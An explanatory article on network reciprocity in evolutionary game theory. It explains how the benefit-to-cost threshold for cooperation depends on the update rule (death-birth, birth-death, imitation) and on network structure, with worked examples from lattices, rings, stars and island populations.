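# Why network reciprocity depends on the network and the update rule

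## What is network reciprocity, and what would make it universal?

Network reciprocity is the promotion of cooperation by a population structure in which individuals interact only with their neighbours. The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how behaviours spread when an individual's success depends on what those around it do. In this field, a cooperator gives something up so that another individual gains more than the cooperator loses. Bacteria, animals and people all cooperate, even though natural selection would seem bound to eliminate such behaviour. Biologists have proposed several explanations, including kinship, repeated encounters and reputation. Network reciprocity requires less, because individuals only have to keep meeting the same few neighbours, without recognising relatives or remembering past meetings. Cooperators then tend to end up beside other cooperators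 and benefit from each other's help.

Whether that is enough depends on the shape of the network and on the rule by which individuals change their behaviour, sometimes even on details of the rule that seem minor.

### Why defectors win when everyone meets everyone

The donation game is the simplest model of the problem. When two individuals meet, a cooperator bears a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. A defector does neither. If c = 1 and b = 3, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gains 3. Whatever the other player does, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating.

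In a well-mixed population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Suppose such a population has eleven individuals, six of whom cooperate. Five of a cooperator's ten possible partners also cooperate, so it earns (5 × 2 − 5 × 1)/10 = 0.5 per meeting on average. Six of a defector's ten possible partners cooperate, so it earns 18/10 = 1.8. If only one cooperator is left, it earns −1 and each defector earns 0.3. The gap is 1.3 in both cases. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) gives payoff formulas for a finite population, and they imply that the gap always equals c + b/(N − 1), where N is the population size, regardless of the number of cooperators.

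In a very large population the gap shrinks to c. The standard model of how the population then changes is the replicator equation, in which a type grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With x as the share of cooperators, it reduces here to dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x). The right-hand side is negative for every mixture, so cooperators die out. Because b does not appear in the equation, this happens however large the benefit is.

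### Four games on one plane

The donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation raises different problems in other games. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), a review of spatial and temporal effects, compares these games by fixing the payoff for mutual cooperation at 1 and for mutual defection at 0. Two numbers then describe any symmetric game with two strategies: S ("sucker"), a cooperator's payoff against a defector, and T ("temptation"), a defector's payoff against a cooperator. Dividing all payoffs in the donation game above by 2 gives S = −0.5 and T = 1.5. The plane with coordinates S and T divides into four regions, each a different game.

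| Game | Payoffs | Outcome under replicator dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmony | S > 0, T < 1 | Everyone cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | S < 0, T < 1 | Everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the start |
| Snowdrift | S > 0, T > 1 | Cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | S < 0, T > 1 | Everyone defects |

In the Stag Hunt, the best reply is to match the other player's move. In Snowdrift (also called Hawk-Dove), the best reply is to do the opposite, so whichever type is rare does better. In both games, the two types earn the same when the share of cooperators is S/(S + T − 1). For a Snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.25, that share is two thirds, and the population settles there. For a Stag Hunt with S = −0.25 and T = 0.5, it is one third, but a population that starts above that share ends in full cooperation, and one that starts below it ends in full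 defection.

These outcomes are the baseline. A network promotes cooperation if more cooperators survive on it than in a well-mixed population playing the same game.

### Nowak and May's lattice

In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the Prisoner's Dilemma on a square lattice with one player on each square. Each player played the game with its eight neighbours and added up the payoffs. (In some versions each player also played itself.) Then all players simultaneously copied their highest-scoring neighbour if its total beat their own. Nowak and May varied T from 1 to 2 and set S to 0. This borderline case is called the "weak Prisoner's Dilemma" because a cooperator neither gains nor loses anything against a defector. Cooperators vanish throughout this range in a well-mixed population, but they survived on the lattice.

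Suppose T = 1.3. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while its neighbours earn 1.3 each, so it defects in the next round. In a three-by-three block of cooperators, the one in the centre has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8, those in the middle of each side earn 5, and those at the corners earn 3. The highest-earning defectors outside the block touch three cooperators and earn 3.9. The other eight cooperators all neighbour the centre, which earns the most, so nobody in the block switches. Each defector touching the block has a cooperator as its best-paid neighbour and copies it, so after one round the block measures five by five.

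A defector facing a long straight edge of cooperators earns 3T, while each cooperator on the edge earns 5, so the edge advances only while T is below 5/3. Above that value a compact block can still hold its ground, because the cooperators just behind the edge earn 8. Nowak and May explained their result by such clusters, in which neighbouring cooperators earn enough from one another to withstand the defectors around them. The result became the standard example of network reciprocity, and simulations have since tested how far it extends to other games, lattices and rules.

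### What a modeller has to choose

Nowak and May made several choices at once, and anyone who builds such a model has to make them too.

Defining a model starts with the game, which is set by a point on the S-T plane and by whether players add up their payoffs or average them over neighbours. The next step is to choose the network. Its simplest property is the degree k, the number of neighbours a node has. Another is the clustering coefficient, the probability that two neighbours of a node are neighbours of each other. It is zero on a square lattice with four neighbours per player and 3/7 with eight, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs of neighbours are then connected. The clustering coefficient is a fixed property of the network, unlike a cluster of cooperators, which is a pattern in the strategies that may be gone a round later.

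Then the modeller needs an update rule, which says how an individual's strategy is replaced, either by reproduction and death or by learning. Six rules cover most of the literature:

- Death-birth updating: a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness.
- Birth-death updating: one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
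- Pairwise comparison: an individual looks at one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that rises with the payoff difference (the Fermi rule is a common form).
- Replicator rule: an individual looks at one random neighbour and copies it only if it did better, with a probability proportional to the difference.
- Unconditional imitation: an individual copies its best-paid neighbour whenever that neighbour did better than itself.
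- Best response: an individual copies nobody and switches to whichever strategy pays most against what its neighbours are doing now.

The rules differ in how much an individual has to know. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* notes that death-birth updating, interpreted as learning, requires information about all of an individual's neighbours, while pairwise comparison requires information about only one. In the two birth and death rules above, reproduction depends on fitness, but *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* also covers versions in which death depends on fitness.

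For example, in a weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.25 on a lattice where each player has four neighbours, a defector might earn 2.5 while its two cooperating neighbours earn 3 and 1 and its two defecting neighbours earn 1.25 and 0. The chance that this defector cooperates next varies widely with the update rule.

| Rule | What happens | Chance of cooperating next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best response | Defecting pays 2.5 here and cooperating would pay 2 | 0% |
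| Replicator rule | Only the cooperator with 3 did better, and only slightly | 2.5% |
| Pairwise comparison (Fermi rule, moderate noise) | Either cooperator may serve as the model | 20% |
| Death-birth, with fitness equal to payoff | Cooperators hold 4 of the neighbours' 5.25 points | 76% |
| Unconditional imitation | The best-paid neighbour is a cooperator with 3 | 100% |

A rule's name may not fully specify it. Roca and colleagues use a "Moran-like" rule, which they also call death-birth, in which the player's own strategy competes alongside its neighbours' strategies. *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2010) uses a Moran rule that excludes the player's own strategy. In the example, the first version gives a 52% chance and the second 76%.

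When players update is a separate choice, and it can change the outcome. Under Nowak and May's rule with eight neighbours and T = 1.1, a single defector surrounded by cooperators earns 8.8, more than anyone else. If all players update together, its eight neighbours become defectors. The nine defectors then lower each other's earnings, the eight new ones switch back, and the pattern alternates between one defector and nine forever. If players update one at a time, the first neighbour to update becomes a defector. Both defectors then earn 7.7, and no player has a reason to switch again, so the number of defectors stays at two.

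The last choice is the strength of selection. A common formula sets fitness to 1 − w + w × payoff, where w lies between 0 and 1. For payoffs of 3 and 1, w = 1 gives fitnesses of 3 and 1, so fitness equals payoff. With w = 0.01 the fitnesses are 1.02 and 1.00, and which strategy spreads depends mostly on chance. The limit in which w goes to zero is called weak selection. Mathematicians like it because it allows exact results, though few would argue that every real game has so little effect on fitness.

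Researchers also measure success in two ways. Those who run simulations usually report the long-run share of cooperators. Roca and colleagues followed 10,000 players for 10,000 time steps, averaged the share over the last 1,000 steps, and repeated this 100 times. Those who work with equations more often calculate a fixation probability, the chance that the descendants or imitators of a single mutant eventually take over the population. In a population of N, a mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has a fixation probability of 1/N, averaged over starting places, so selection favours a cooperator whose fixation probability exceeds 1/N. Some works, such as *Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion*, instead compare a cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors with a defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators. For the donation game, researchers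 usually report a critical benefit-to-cost ratio, the value of b/c above which selection favours cooperation.

The two measures can give different results for the same population. Without mutation, any finite well-mixed population playing Snowdrift ends up with only one type. But when selection acts slowly compared with play, the time this takes grows exponentially with population size, so a simulation of reasonable length shows a stable mixture.

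### Universality, and the lack of it

In physics, universality means that large-scale behaviour does not depend on microscopic detail. The classic cases are phase transitions. As a magnet nears the temperature at which it loses its magnetism, its magnetisation falls to zero as a power of the remaining temperature difference. The exponent is the same for materials with quite different atoms, and depends only on coarse features such as the number of dimensions and the range of the forces. Systems with the same exponents form a universality class.

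Evolutionary games have an example of universality. As T rises on a lattice, cooperators eventually die out, and Roca and colleagues report that under random update rules this extinction belongs to a known class called directed percolation, which also contains simple models of epidemics. In two dimensions, the share of cooperators near the threshold, the value of T at which cooperation collapses, shrinks roughly as the distance to the threshold raised to the power 0.58. (Under unconditional imitation, which is deterministic, the share drops abruptly.) This kind of universality is not much use to a biologist, because although the power stays the same from one random rule to the next, the threshold changes with the lattice and the amount of noise in the rule.

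For network reciprocity to be universal in a practical sense, a claim such as "meeting only one's neighbours helps cooperators" would need to hold for any plausible network and update rule, or at least depend only on a few measurable things, such as the number of neighbours. One could then apply it to a colony of bacteria or a village without knowing exactly how behaviour passes from one individual to the next. The choice of update rule does change the outcome on a network, but the hope for universality was reasonable because, according to Roca and colleagues, that choice generally does not change the outcome in a well-mixed population.

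Cardillo and colleagues named the problem in 2010. They accepted that cooperators in clusters can outperform the defectors at their borders, but wrote of a "lack of universality of the evolutionary outcomes" when one changes the network or the dynamics. For this they cited the 2009 review and an earlier simulation study by the same three researchers, *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008). Sánchez is an author of all three works, so the phrase summarizes a line of research he had contributed to. Cardillo and colleagues were worried about applications, because if there are many possible rules and networks, and no reason in advance to prefer one, nobody can say which model's prediction should hold for a real population. They responded by letting update rules evolve along with strategies.

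Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues made a similar complaint about a much smaller detail in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (2013). Death-birth and birth-death updating, as they define them, differ only in the order of two events, and natural populations don't strictly follow either order. They wrote that whether structure can promote cooperation "should not hinge on a simplifying assumption".

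## Why does the same network favour cooperation under one update rule and not under another?

Zukewich and colleagues argued that the order of birth and death should not determine whether cooperation can spread. On regular graphs, where every node has the same degree k, the outcome depends on who competes with whom, not on that order. A cooperator gains no advantage from helping neighbours it competes with, but it can gain one if it competes with individuals further away. Under weak selection, one can calculate how large the benefit must be for this to happen.

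### The thresholds

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, asked when a single cooperator, placed at random among defectors, has more than a 1/N chance of taking over the population. They used the donation game, weak selection and populations much larger than k. Under death-birth updating, selection favours the cooperator if b/c exceeds k.

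They also studied imitation updating, under which a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness. Roca and colleagues call this rule "Moran-like". For selection to favour cooperation under it, b/c has to exceed k + 2. Under birth-death updating, selection opposes cooperation however large b is. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, found that pairwise comparison gives the same result as birth-death updating.

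On a large square lattice with four neighbours per player, selection favours cooperation under death-birth updating but not under imitation when the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is 5. When b/c is 7, selection favours cooperation under both rules. Under birth-death updating or pairwise comparison, selection does not favour cooperation at any value of b/c.

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived these thresholds with pair approximation, which tracks how often two neighbours share a strategy and assumes that nodes further away have no direct influence. This is exact only for an infinite network without loops, so they checked the thresholds by simulation, with a million runs per setting, on cycles, lattices, random networks and scale-free networks (in which a few nodes have very many links). The simulations agreed well with the thresholds, although b/c had to be somewhat above k, by a larger margin with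 100 individuals than with 500.

### A ring of players

The reason for the difference is easy to see on a ring, where each player has two neighbours. The descendants of one cooperator always form an unbroken block, which can grow or shrink only at its two ends. If b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator inside the block earns 2b − 2c = 4, and the last cooperator at either end earns b − 2c = 1. The defector next to that last cooperator earns b = 3, and defectors further out earn nothing.

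Under birth-death updating, the border moves when one of the two individuals beside it reproduces and its offspring replaces the neighbour on the other side. The last cooperator has a payoff of 1 and the first defector has 3, so the border tends to move into the block of cooperators. Raising b doesn't help, because each of the two has one cooperating neighbour and the defector's payoff remains 2c higher.

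Under death-birth updating, the border moves when one of these two individuals dies. If the defector dies, the last cooperator (payoff 1) competes for the empty place with the next defector (payoff 0). If the cooperator dies, the cooperator behind it (payoff 4) competes with the first defector (payoff 3). The cooperator has the better odds in both cases, and the condition for this is b > 2c each time.

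Imitation differs from death-birth only in that the updating individual's own payoff counts towards keeping its current strategy. This favours defectors at the border, where the defector earns more than the cooperator. With fitness equal to 1 + 0.01 × payoff, the first defector becomes a cooperator in 33.2% of its updates, while the last cooperator becomes a defector in 33.4% of its updates, so the block tends to shrink slightly. The block tends to grow only if b > 4c, which is the condition b/c > k + 2 with k = 2.

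### Competing with neighbours, or with neighbours' neighbours

The same reasoning works on any regular graph if one adds up an individual's chances of gaining and losing a place.

Under birth-death updating, an individual gains a place when it reproduces, which happens with probability proportional to its fitness. It loses its place when a neighbour's offspring replaces it. When one of its k neighbours reproduces, the offspring replaces it with probability 1/k, so its chance of losing its place is proportional to its neighbours' average fitness. On average, it therefore gains places if it is fitter than the average neighbour.

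Under death-birth updating everyone runs the same risk of dying. An individual gains by winning vacant places next to it, and its rivals for such a place are the vacancy's other neighbours, who live two steps away. It comes out ahead if it is fitter than the average individual found by taking two random steps from its own node. (One time in k the second step leads back, so the average includes the individual itself.)

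A cooperator's help goes to its neighbours. Birth-death updating makes these same neighbours its competitors, while death-birth updating makes it compete with others.

### Counting with ancestral lines

How much this matters depends on how often individuals one, two or three steps apart share a strategy. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, calculated these frequencies by tracing ancestry backwards. The strategy at a node came from a neighbouring node, which got it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Each line of ancestry is therefore a random walk on the network. When two lines meet, the two individuals have a common ancestor, and they share a strategy if no mutation has occurred since that ancestor lived.

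Let tₙ be the expected time until two lines meet if they start at the two ends of an n-step random walk, with time counted in moves by either line. Allen and colleagues proved that, without selection, this coalescence time is also the expected time for which the two starting nodes hold different strategies between the appearance of a single mutant and one type taking over.

On a regular graph one can find these times by hand. Since a walk of no steps ends where it began, t₀ = 0. Now lengthen an n-step walk by one step. If its ends lie at different nodes, the extra step is one of the moves that the two lines would have made anyway, so the expected wait drops by 1. If the walk has returned to its start, the extra step separates two lines that were together, and the wait rises from 0 to t₁. With pₙ as the chance that an n-step walk has returned, this gives

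tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + pₙ(t₁ + 1) − 1.

After a very long walk the starting point no longer matters, so pₙ averages 1/N and tₙ stops changing on average. That is possible only if t₁ + 1 = N, and so

tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + N pₙ − 1.

A walk of no steps is always at its start (p₀ = 1), a walk of one step never is (p₁ = 0), and a walk of two steps has returned with chance p₂ = 1/k. Therefore

- t₁ = N − 1
- t₂ = N − 2
- t₃ = N − 3 + N/k

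*Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks* (2022) lists the same three values, which hold on every regular graph. For longer walks, the formula holds only if pₙ is also the same at every node.

The thresholds follow from comparing payoffs, averaged per neighbour. Let T be the total time until one type has taken over. A cooperator pays c for all of that time, and a neighbour of it cooperates for T − t₁, so it collects b(T − t₁) − cT. An individual two steps away cooperates for T − t₂, and its own neighbours, three steps from the first cooperator, cooperate for T − t₃. It collects b(T − t₃) − c(T − t₂). Under death-birth updating these two compete, T cancels, and selection favours cooperation if

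b(t₃ − t₁) > c t₂.

Under birth-death updating the competitor is one step away and collects b(T − t₂) − c(T − t₁). The condition becomes

b(t₂ − t₁) > c t₁.

Because t₂ − t₁ = −1, the left side is negative and the right side is positive, so no benefit is large enough.

For 100 individuals with four neighbours each, the coalescence times are t₁ = 99, t₂ = 98 and t₃ = 122. Death-birth updating favours cooperation when 23b > 98c, so the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must exceed 98/23, or about 4.26. Birth-death updating would favour cooperation only if −b > 99c, which is impossible when b and c are positive.

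For N individuals with k neighbours each, the death-birth threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). It approaches k from above as the population grows, which explains why cooperation needed ratios above k in the simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues. With four neighbours each, the threshold is 4.02 for 1,000 individuals. With ten, it is 12.25 for 100 individuals and 10.4 for 500. If k is N/2 or more, no ratio suffices, because a network that dense behaves too much like a well-mixed population.

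The formula depends only on the graph's size N and degree k, so under weak selection two regular graphs with the same N and k have the same threshold, even if their clustering coefficients differ.

Imitation fits the same scheme because, as Ohtsuki and colleagues observed, it can be treated as death-birth updating on a network where every individual is also its own neighbour. With k = 4, the competitor is then the cooperator itself with weight 1/25, a neighbour with weight 8/25 and an individual two steps away with weight 16/25. Averaging the payoffs with these weights gives a threshold of 6.56 for 100 individuals, which falls to 6 in a large population.

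These results assume weak selection, but Allen and colleagues found that their predicted thresholds remained accurate in simulations with somewhat stronger selection. They simulated death-birth updating on irregular networks of 100 individuals with a fitness cost of 2.5%, which an earlier study had measured for a cooperative behaviour in yeast. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) uses the same method, expressing its threshold as a ratio of two quantities computed from coalescence times.

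### Where selection acts, and in what order

Death-birth and birth-death updating differ in the order of events and in the point at which they apply fitness. To separate these differences, one can add a version of each rule in which fitness affects survival instead of reproduction. This gives four rules, and *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* uses a capital letter to mark the event that depends on fitness.

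| Rule | Draw from the whole population | Draw among the neighbours | Cooperation on a large regular graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dB | Anyone may die | Fitter neighbours are more likely to fill the place | Favoured if b/c > k |
| bD | Anyone may reproduce | Less fit neighbours are more likely to lose their place | Favoured if b/c > k |
| Bd | Fitter individuals are more likely to reproduce | Any neighbour may lose its place | Never favoured |
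| Db | Less fit individuals are more likely to die | Any neighbour may fill the place | Never favoured |

Cooperation can win when fitness affects the local draw (dB and bD) but not when it affects the global draw (Db and Bd), whether birth or death comes first. When fitness affects the local draw, the neighbours of one node compete with each other, and they are two steps apart. When it affects the global draw, an individual effectively competes with its own neighbours, because a random neighbour is replaced when the individual reproduces or fills the empty place when the individual dies.

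Pairwise comparison shows that the distance between competitors is the cause. The rule picks an individual to update from the whole population, regardless of fitness. Yet cooperation fares as badly as under Bd, because the individual then compares itself with a single neighbour, one step away.

### Taylor's cancellation

Biologists encountered this problem before anyone studied games on networks. In a "viscous" population, where offspring stay close to their place of birth, neighbours tend to be relatives. That ought to favour altruism, since help goes to individuals who probably carry the same gene. But neighbours also compete for the same places, so helping one relative may harm another.

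Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, showed that the two effects cancel exactly in a population divided into patches. A simulation by Wilson and colleagues, published the same year, had suggested the same. A companion paper by Taylor, also from 1992, traces this concern to W. D. Hamilton, the founder of kin selection theory. Hamilton wrote in 1964 that an altruistic gene would spread more slowly where each group has a fixed number of offspring, and he credited the observation to J. B. S. Haldane's 1924 work on competition between siblings.

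The coalescence times show the same cancellation. In the example with N = 100 individuals, a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators for T − 99 units of time, so it benefits from having relatives nearby. But the neighbour it competes with under birth-death updating also has relatives nearby, and its neighbours cooperate for T − 98 units. The help cancels except for one unit of time in the neighbour's favour, but the cost of cooperating remains. The cooperator's total disadvantage is (N − 1)c + b. Dividing by N − 1 gives c + b/(N − 1), which is the gap between cooperators and defectors in a well-mixed population, so the network doesn't help cooperators.

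Zukewich and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two rules to mortality. Under birth-death updating, an individual's risk of losing its place rises with its neighbours' fitness, so a cooperator raises its own mortality by helping them. Under death-birth updating, everyone has the same chance of dying, so Zukewich and colleagues conclude that competition between relatives has no effect. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the individuals who compete for an empty place live two steps apart and are often relatives.

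A rule that spreads competition over the whole population makes cooperation easier still. *Cellular cooperation with shift updating and repulsion* describes a "shift" rule in which one individual reproduces in proportion to fitness, a random individual anywhere in the population dies, and the individuals between them each move one place to close the gap. On a large ring, this rule favours cooperation when b > c, whereas death-birth updating requires b > 2c. No matter how many defectors there are, only the two beside the block of cooperators receive any benefit, while nearly every cooperator has a positive net payoff. In two dimensions, however, moving individuals along random shortest paths breaks up the clusters of cooperators, and cooperation fails even at b/c = 4.

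### Mixing the two rules

Zukewich and colleagues responded to the problem by studying a mixture of the two rules. Each step follows the death-birth rule with probability δ and the birth-death rule otherwise. In a large population on a regular graph, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k/δ.

The formula comes from adding the two conditions above with weights δ and 1 − δ. At δ = 1 it gives the death-birth result. As δ falls towards 0, the threshold rises without limit, and at δ = 0 cooperation is never favoured. With four neighbours, the benefit has to exceed 8 times the cost if half the steps are death-birth, and 40 times if a tenth are. Simulations on a small square lattice, with equal shares of the two rules, agreed well with the predictions.

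Zukewich and colleagues concluded that the birth-death result is the fragile one, because any share of death-birth steps makes cooperation possible. In a finite population, however, that share must exceed a minimum. With 100 individuals and four neighbours each, cooperation is favoured if b(23δ − (1 − δ)) > c(98δ + 99(1 − δ)), where δ is the share of death-birth steps. The left side is positive only if δ exceeds 1/24, so below about 4% cooperation cannot be favoured, however large the benefit. Even where it can be, a threshold of 40 or 400 for b/c excludes most plausible forms of help. The mixed rule removes the sudden jump between the two models, but predicting whether a given population will cooperate still requires knowing δ. *Mixed updating in structured populations* (Brewster, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the mixture to irregular networks for mutants whose fitness is fixed rather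 than determined by a game.

### The network as a change of game

Ohtsuki and Nowak found a compact way to express what each rule does, and it covers other games too. On a large regular graph with k > 2 and under weak selection, strategies change as they would in a well-mixed population playing a different game. They derived this by pair approximation. On the S-T plane, where mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection 0, these two payoffs stay as they are. A cooperator's payoff against a defector changes from S to S + H, and a defector's payoff against a cooperator changes from T to T − H. The modified payoff matrix is therefore

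| | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperator | 1 | S + H |
| Defector | T − H | 0 |

and the rule determines H:

| Rule | H |
| --- | --- |
| Birth-death and pairwise comparison | (1 + S − T)/(k − 2) |
| Death-birth | (k + 1 + S − T)/((k + 1)(k − 2)) |
| Imitation | (k + 3 + 3S − 3T)/((k + 3)(k − 2)) |

A positive H helps cooperators. In each formula, cooperation is favoured by R − P, the difference between what a cooperator and a defector earn when each meets its own kind. It is opposed by T − S, the difference between what a defector and a cooperator earn when they meet each other. The two terms have equal weight under birth-death updating, but R − P has k + 1 times the weight of T − S under death-birth updating and (k + 3)/3 times under imitation. As k grows, H shrinks to zero and the result approaches that of a well-mixed population.

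In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, S = −0.25 and T = 1.25. On a network with four neighbours per player, death-birth updating gives H = 0.35, which changes the payoffs to S = 0.1 and T = 0.9. This is a Harmony game, so cooperators take over. Imitation gives H = 0.18, which is slightly too small to move the game out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Birth-death updating gives H = −0.25, which makes the dilemma harsher, and the players behave as if they were in a well-mixed population with b/c = 3 instead of 5.

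Outside the donation game, the update rule can also determine whether cooperators and defectors coexist. Ohtsuki and Nowak give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5, mutual defection pays 1, and a defector gets 8 against a cooperator, who gets 0. Karev (2024), in *Natural Selection between Two Games and Replicator Dynamics on Graphs*, worked out the payoff corrections for this game with three neighbours per player. Death-birth updating changes the 0 to 2 and the 8 to 6, which turns the game into a Snowdrift game, and the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. Imitation leaves the payoffs unchanged. Birth-death updating changes the 0 to −4 and the 8 to 12.

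Under birth-death updating, H is positive only if T is less than 1 + S. No Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies this, since T is above 1 and S is below 0, but parts of the Snowdrift and Stag Hunt regions do. In those parts, the network helps cooperators, even though they never win a donation game under this rule. Elsewhere in the Snowdrift region, it harms them. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that this agrees with earlier simulations by Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli, who used a form of pairwise comparison and found that a lattice can reduce cooperation in Snowdrift.

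### How far "never" extends

The claim that birth-death updating never favours cooperation first came from an approximation, and mathematicians have since proved it for certain cases. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, proved it for the donation game on every regular graph under weak selection, for any initial number and arrangement of cooperators. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* extends the result, for both Bd and Db, to networks whose links differ in strength, provided the link strengths at each node add up to the same total.

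Under death-birth updating, the starting arrangement of cooperators matters in small populations. Chen and colleagues found that placing a second cooperator next to the first lowers the critical benefit-to-cost ratio, while placing two cooperators at random leaves it, on average, the same as for one. On some small networks, adding cooperators in certain places makes the ratio infinite. As the population grows, the ratio tends to k for every arrangement.

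These proofs do not cover strong selection, or populations in which individuals play with one set of neighbours and compete with another. Zukewich and colleagues note that separating the two sets could make competition between relatives outweigh the benefit of having them nearby. The proofs also leave out networks in which individuals differ in the total strength of their ties, as they do when all links are equally strong but some individuals have more of them. In such networks the death-birth threshold depends on more than N and k, and finding it requires solving Allen and colleagues' equations for the particular network.

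## How does the threshold for cooperation change from one network to another?

Allen and colleagues' equations apply to any connected network, including networks whose links differ in strength. Their main model assumes death-birth updating, weak selection and payoffs averaged over neighbours, and the thresholds below use the same assumptions unless stated otherwise. Under these assumptions, the threshold for networks of 100 individuals can be close to 1 or above 2,000, and on some networks no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

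### A formula for any network

Each link has a weight, which sets how often its two ends play each other and how likely one is to fill the other's place. A random walk follows a link with a chance proportional to its weight. The critical benefit-to-cost ratio is then

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁),

where tₙ is again the expected time until two lines of ancestry meet if they start at the ends of an n-step walk. On an irregular network the starting node matters, so the average gives each node a weight proportional to the total weight of its links. Without selection, a mutant's chance of taking over from a node is proportional to the same total.

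As on regular graphs, t₂ measures how much longer a cooperator bears the cost than its competitor two steps away, and t₃ − t₁ measures how much more help the cooperator receives.

Finding these times first requires the expected meeting time for every pair of nodes. At each step, one of the two lines, chosen at random, moves. The meeting time for a pair is therefore 1 plus the average meeting time from the positions the lines may occupy next. This gives one linear equation per pair, or 4,950 equations for 100 nodes, which a computer solves easily.

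A path of four nodes, A–B–C–D, is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the lines start at A and B. If A's line moves, it reaches B and they meet. If B's line moves, it goes to A half the time, where they also meet, and otherwise to C. Writing AB for the meeting time from A and B, and using the path's symmetry, the equations are

- AB = 1 + AC/4
- BC = 1 + AC/2
- AD = 1 + AC
- AC = 1 + BC/2 + AB/4 + AD/4

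The solution is AC = 32/7, AB = 15/7, BC = 23/7 and AD = 39/7. Averaging over walks of one, two and three steps gives t₁ = 53/21, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ = 61/21, so the threshold is t₂/(t₃ − t₁) = 32/(61 − 53) = 4.

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) extends the method to games that change over time, still under death-birth updating. The calculation traces three lines of ancestry as well as two.

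### From the ring to the star

The table gives thresholds that follow from the formulas of Allen and colleagues.

| Network | Critical b/c |
| --- | --- |
| Ring of 100 | 2.04 |
| Square lattice of 100, four neighbours each | 4.26 |
| Complete graph of 100 | −99 |
| Star (one hub, any number of leaves) | Infinite |
| Star with its leaves linked in pairs, many leaves | 8 |
| Star with its leaves linked in a ring, many leaves | 7.69 |
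| Two stars of 50, joined at their hubs | 2.54 |
| Two large stars, joined leaf to leaf | 2.8 |
| Two large stars, a leaf of one joined to the hub of the other | 3 |
| Many large stars, every hub joined to every other | 1.5 |

A negative threshold arises when t₃ is smaller than t₁, so that a cooperator's competitors get more help than it does. No positive benefit can then make up for the cost, but selection can favour spite, which is harming others at a cost to oneself. In the complete graph of 100, a lone spiteful individual loses c, and each of the other 99 meets it in one of every 99 encounters. If it does harm h per encounter, each of them loses h/99 on average, so selection favours spite when h exceeds 99c, which corresponds to a threshold of −99.

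On a star, t₃ equals t₁ and selection favours neither cooperation nor spite. A walk alternates between the hub and a leaf, so a three-step walk has the same chance of ending at each node as a one-step walk from the same start. In the game, payoffs matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete to replace it, because only the hub can replace a dead leaf. The hub is every leaf's only partner, so all the leaves have received the same benefit, and the cooperators among them have payoffs lower by c than the defectors.

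Allen and colleagues proved that on any network of three or more nodes, a positive threshold is always greater than 1, though it can be arbitrarily close to 1. So selection in this model never favors cooperation whose cost exceeds its benefit.

A network with a lower threshold can give cooperators a smaller advantage. To first order, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is 1/N multiplied by 1 + (w/2)(b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂), where w is the strength of selection. With w = 0.001, c = 1 and b = 10, the chance exceeds 1/100 by about 6.6% on the lattice but by only 0.7% on the two joined stars of 50, which have the lower threshold. Meeting times on the joined stars are short, so selection has little time to act. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out that the critical ratio alone is not enough to compare two structures.

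### Why joining two uncooperative groups can help

A single link between the hubs of two stars turns a network on which cooperation is impossible into one with a threshold of about 2.5. The link lets the stars compete with each other. Suppose one star consists entirely of cooperators and the other entirely of defectors. If the defecting hub dies, the cooperating hub competes for its place with a payoff close to b − c, against leaves that earn nothing. If the cooperating hub dies, its leaves compete for its place with a payoff of b − c, against a defecting hub that earns almost nothing. Cooperators have the better odds in both cases as long as b is greater than c.

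Inside each star, cooperators still lose. The outcome depends on how the two kinds of contest balance. For m large stars with all hubs joined, the threshold of Allen and colleagues is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), and one can rewrite the condition as

2(m − 1)(b − c) > (m + 1)c.

The left side comes from contests between stars, and the right side from contests among the leaves of one star. With one star (m = 1), the left side is zero, so cooperation fails. With two stars b must exceed 2.5c, with three 2c, and with very many 1.5c.

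The same thing happens when one divides a complete graph into separate groups, or "islands", with only very weak links between them. With 100 individuals and equal islands, the threshold changes as follows:

| Islands | Members of each | Critical b/c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | −99 |
| 2 | 50 | 2,401 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.26 |
| 50 | 2 | Approaches 1 |

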